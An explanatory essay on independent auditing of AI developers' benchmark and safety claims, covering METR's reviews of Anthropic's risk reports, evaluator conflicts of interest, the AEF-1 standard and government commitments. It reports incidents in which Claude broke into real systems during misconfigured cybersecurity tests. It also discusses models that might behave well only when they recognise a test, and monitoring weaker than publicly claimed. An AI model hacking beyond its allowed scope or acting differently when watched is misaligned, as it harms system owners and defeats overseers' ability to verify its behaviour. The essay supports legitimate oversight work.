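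Checking a developer's claims requires the company's records. To verify the 71.0% that Northfield advertised, an outsider could pick 100 of the 2,000 recorded attempts at random and regrade them. If Northfield had graded 5% of all attempts wrongly, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 1% (0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006). But sampling can't reveal runs that Northfield left out of the record. To find those, the outsider would have to compare the record with the company's logs of computer use.

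Auditing a company means examining how it works, rather than checking whether one number is right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. For benchmarks, an auditor could ask whether the people who train a model can see the private tests, and whether someone logs every run.

These jobs require different degrees of independence. The digital-rights organisation CDT (2025) recommends matching an assessment's independence and scope to its goal. It also wants auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined.

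### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best example of an outsider checking a developer's claims concerns safety rather than the benchmark scores published at a model's launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that their developer didn't intend. It reasoned that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knew about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it had missed was very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour. Monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of what remained. Anthropic conceded that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

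In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

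The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not have learned this from any reporting form, because Anthropic had chosen what to leave out.

METR's conclusion also depends on the kind of measurement that has caused problems elsewhere. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion is only as reliable as the tests of those capabilities. The report covered Mythos 5, and two months earlier METR's own tests had failed to put an upper limit on that model's capabilities.

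Outside reviews can also lead a company to correct itself. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR published that review with an updated one and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

Preparing material for METR exposed a mistake that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which a set-up error had connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions said it was in a simulation. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff discovered a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case. The company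 then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case itself, but might not have done so if it hadn't had to share its records with METR.

### Deeper access and more redactions

METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR's team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

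The main measurement was Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration measurement error, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

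METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This is more useful than the 1.9 figure alone because it accounts for doubts about the benchmarks as well as the statistical margin of error.

METR was also able to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public risk report said AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.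 The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it made the factor sound more clearly below two than it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

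### What makes an evaluator independent

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's sensible test for conflicts of interest. METR staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The answer depends on at least five things, and an evaluator can do well on one and badly on another.

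The most familiar conditions for an evaluator's independence concern *money*. In September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The letter allows an ordinary fee. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it used free tokens. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. The rule against other business matters especially for consultancies such as Accenture, which also works with Anthropic, because they often have many large technology companies as clients.

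An evaluator's *staff* can have personal ties to AI companies that don't appear in its financial accounts. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Such ties are harder to avoid in AI evaluation, because much of the expertise in testing the newest models comes from the companies that build them.

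Evaluators' access usually depends on the company's goodwill. Gyges argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. The forum's letter asks for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. A company could promise all of that and still choose a friendlier evaluator the next year.

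Anthropic's control over what METR publishes about it has changed several times. Anthropic could review and edit the September summary on Mythos 5.1. It could veto or redact the October review of its risk report, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's findings under the terms it announced on October 15. It can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

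The forum's letter would limit how long redaction can take and allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. A company could probably justify most of the November redactions as protecting intellectual property, so these limits would do more to prevent long delays than to keep evidence public.

The choice of tests gets less attention than financial ties, but it can matter as much. An evaluator with no such ties can still reach a misleading conclusion if the company decides which results it sees. METR faced this risk when it relied on Anthropic's 212 benchmark scores, even if Anthropic chose them in good faith.

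Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, and he is right that METR has no authority to stop Anthropic from relying on a weak argument. But the conclusion is too strong if it means METR can't find or publish anything unwelcome. A month later, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The AI Evaluator Forum has also written a more detailed standard, AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its conditions include that the company under evaluation has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly discloses possible conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete a checklist that covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. In its letter, the forum cites AEF-1 as one example of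 the terms that evaluations need and says it already has early adopters, linking to work by METR, SecureBio and another evaluator, Transluce.

Bak-Coleman's first post, on November 28, traced links between AI companies, the charities that fund evaluators, and the evaluators' staff. It didn't discuss AEF-1. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that support the organisations judging those companies. Bak-Coleman asked whether readers would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. Bak-Coleman expected the replies that some donors have moved their holdings into charitable funds and that former employees have sold their shares, but argued that the structure matters more than any person's intentions.

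People involved with the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which set out what the standard misses. The post appeared on December 3, so the forum has had little time to answer.

The checklist's clearest gap is recent and future employment. It covers only people who work for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it misses someone who left last month or has an offer for next month. Bak-Coleman found both situations at METR. One person on the November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic, and a former OpenAI employee contributed to a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. METR had disclosed the job talks, which this question did not require, but the checklist for the OpenAI report did not mention the former employee's recent job. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison,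 treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the arrangement. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A conflict like this could make an assessment of OpenAI too harsh, which would mislead readers as much as one that was too kind.

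Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 says too little about relatives, friends and colleagues, and that it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps would be fairly easy to close. The evaluator could ask major donors to declare their holdings, then publish the answers. If a panel needs the expertise of someone with a conflict of interest, it could follow the rule American heart specialists use when writing guidelines. Someone with a relevant tie to a drug company, or to its competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

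An evaluator may soften a report to get invited to test the company's next model. This is harder to deal with because no disclosure form can show whether it happened. The remedy would be to make access depend less on the company, for example by guaranteeing it in law or appointing evaluators for fixed terms.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A third party that runs a benchmark can still depend on a company whose models it tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so it could in principle use problems its competitors have never seen to choose between trial versions of a model.

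Epoch AI discloses the funding and publishes a conflict-of-interest statement. It has released its code, the instructions it gives to models, and logs of attempts at the 12 public problems. Each model can use up to a million tokens per problem and must submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Outsiders can therefore check the set-up quite thoroughly, but they can't see most of the problems.

A useful addition would be separate scores for the problems that OpenAI can see and the ones it can't. If OpenAI's models did unusually well on the first group while other companies' models did equally well on both, OpenAI's access would be a likely explanation. This comparison could miss a small advantage, though. If the second group had only 50 problems, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

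### Why access is not enough

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation as well as its independence. An honest evaluator with full access may still have no good way to tell whether a model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outside access produces useful results. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

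METR's work supports this. It had early access to Mythos 5 but didn't have enough hard tasks to find the model's limits. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, it had an estimate that could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why auditors may struggle even inside a company. Auditing works when someone makes a clear claim that an outsider can check, but AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk. They report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" promises more than the science can yet support.

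In some cases, though, deeper access makes a better test possible. A deceptive model might behave well only when it recognises a test, so Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings.

Some companies that build products with AI prefer to do their own testing. *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. In-house testing has several benefits for a company buying a model. The test tasks resemble the company's work, the company can test the model in the tools it will use, and the answers are unlikely to be on the web. The company also bears the consequences of its own mistakes, so it has no reason to overstate the model's performance.

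A developer that tests its own product for an advertisement has an incentive to report high scores. In-house tests are also often small. If a model solves 80% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error on that score is about 11 percentage points either way.

### What companies and governments have promised

Outside evaluation is becoming more common, but the new commitments mostly concern safety.

| Commitment | Status | What outsiders examine | Covers advertised scores? |
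|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, auditors due by December 31, 2026 | Internal safety controls | Apparently not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, annual audits from 2028 | Large developers' safety practices | Apparently not |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to the AI Act | Tests for severe, large-scale risks | Only scores that the company uses to assess those risks |
| Embedded teams at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, began in 2026 | Models' abilities, risks and safety practices | Only indirectly |

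In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start before they know exactly what to check.

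Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But nothing in the law's stated purpose suggests that auditors will have to check whether a coding score in a launch post was fair.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to covering benchmarks. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code asks signatories to test their most advanced models for "systemic" risks, using methods that can include benchmarks, and to have qualified independent evaluators test the models too. A company can skip the outside tests if its model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

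Anthropic's embedded team from METR can look at benchmark data, as the November assessment did, but its task is to assess risk. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November but does not appear to have asked them to verify the scores in its launch tables.

This is a missed opportunity, because an advertised score is the kind of specific claim that Cotra says is missing in safety. An auditor already inside a company could regrade a sample of answers, count the private versions the company tested, and confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. These checks would take far less judgement than deciding whether a model might deceive its developer.

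But an auditor inside one company can verify only that company's scores. Northfield's auditor could confirm Heron 2's 71.0% without learning how the rival got its 69.0%. If both scores were accurate but came from different harnesses, someone outside the two companies would still have to run both models under the same conditions to compare them.
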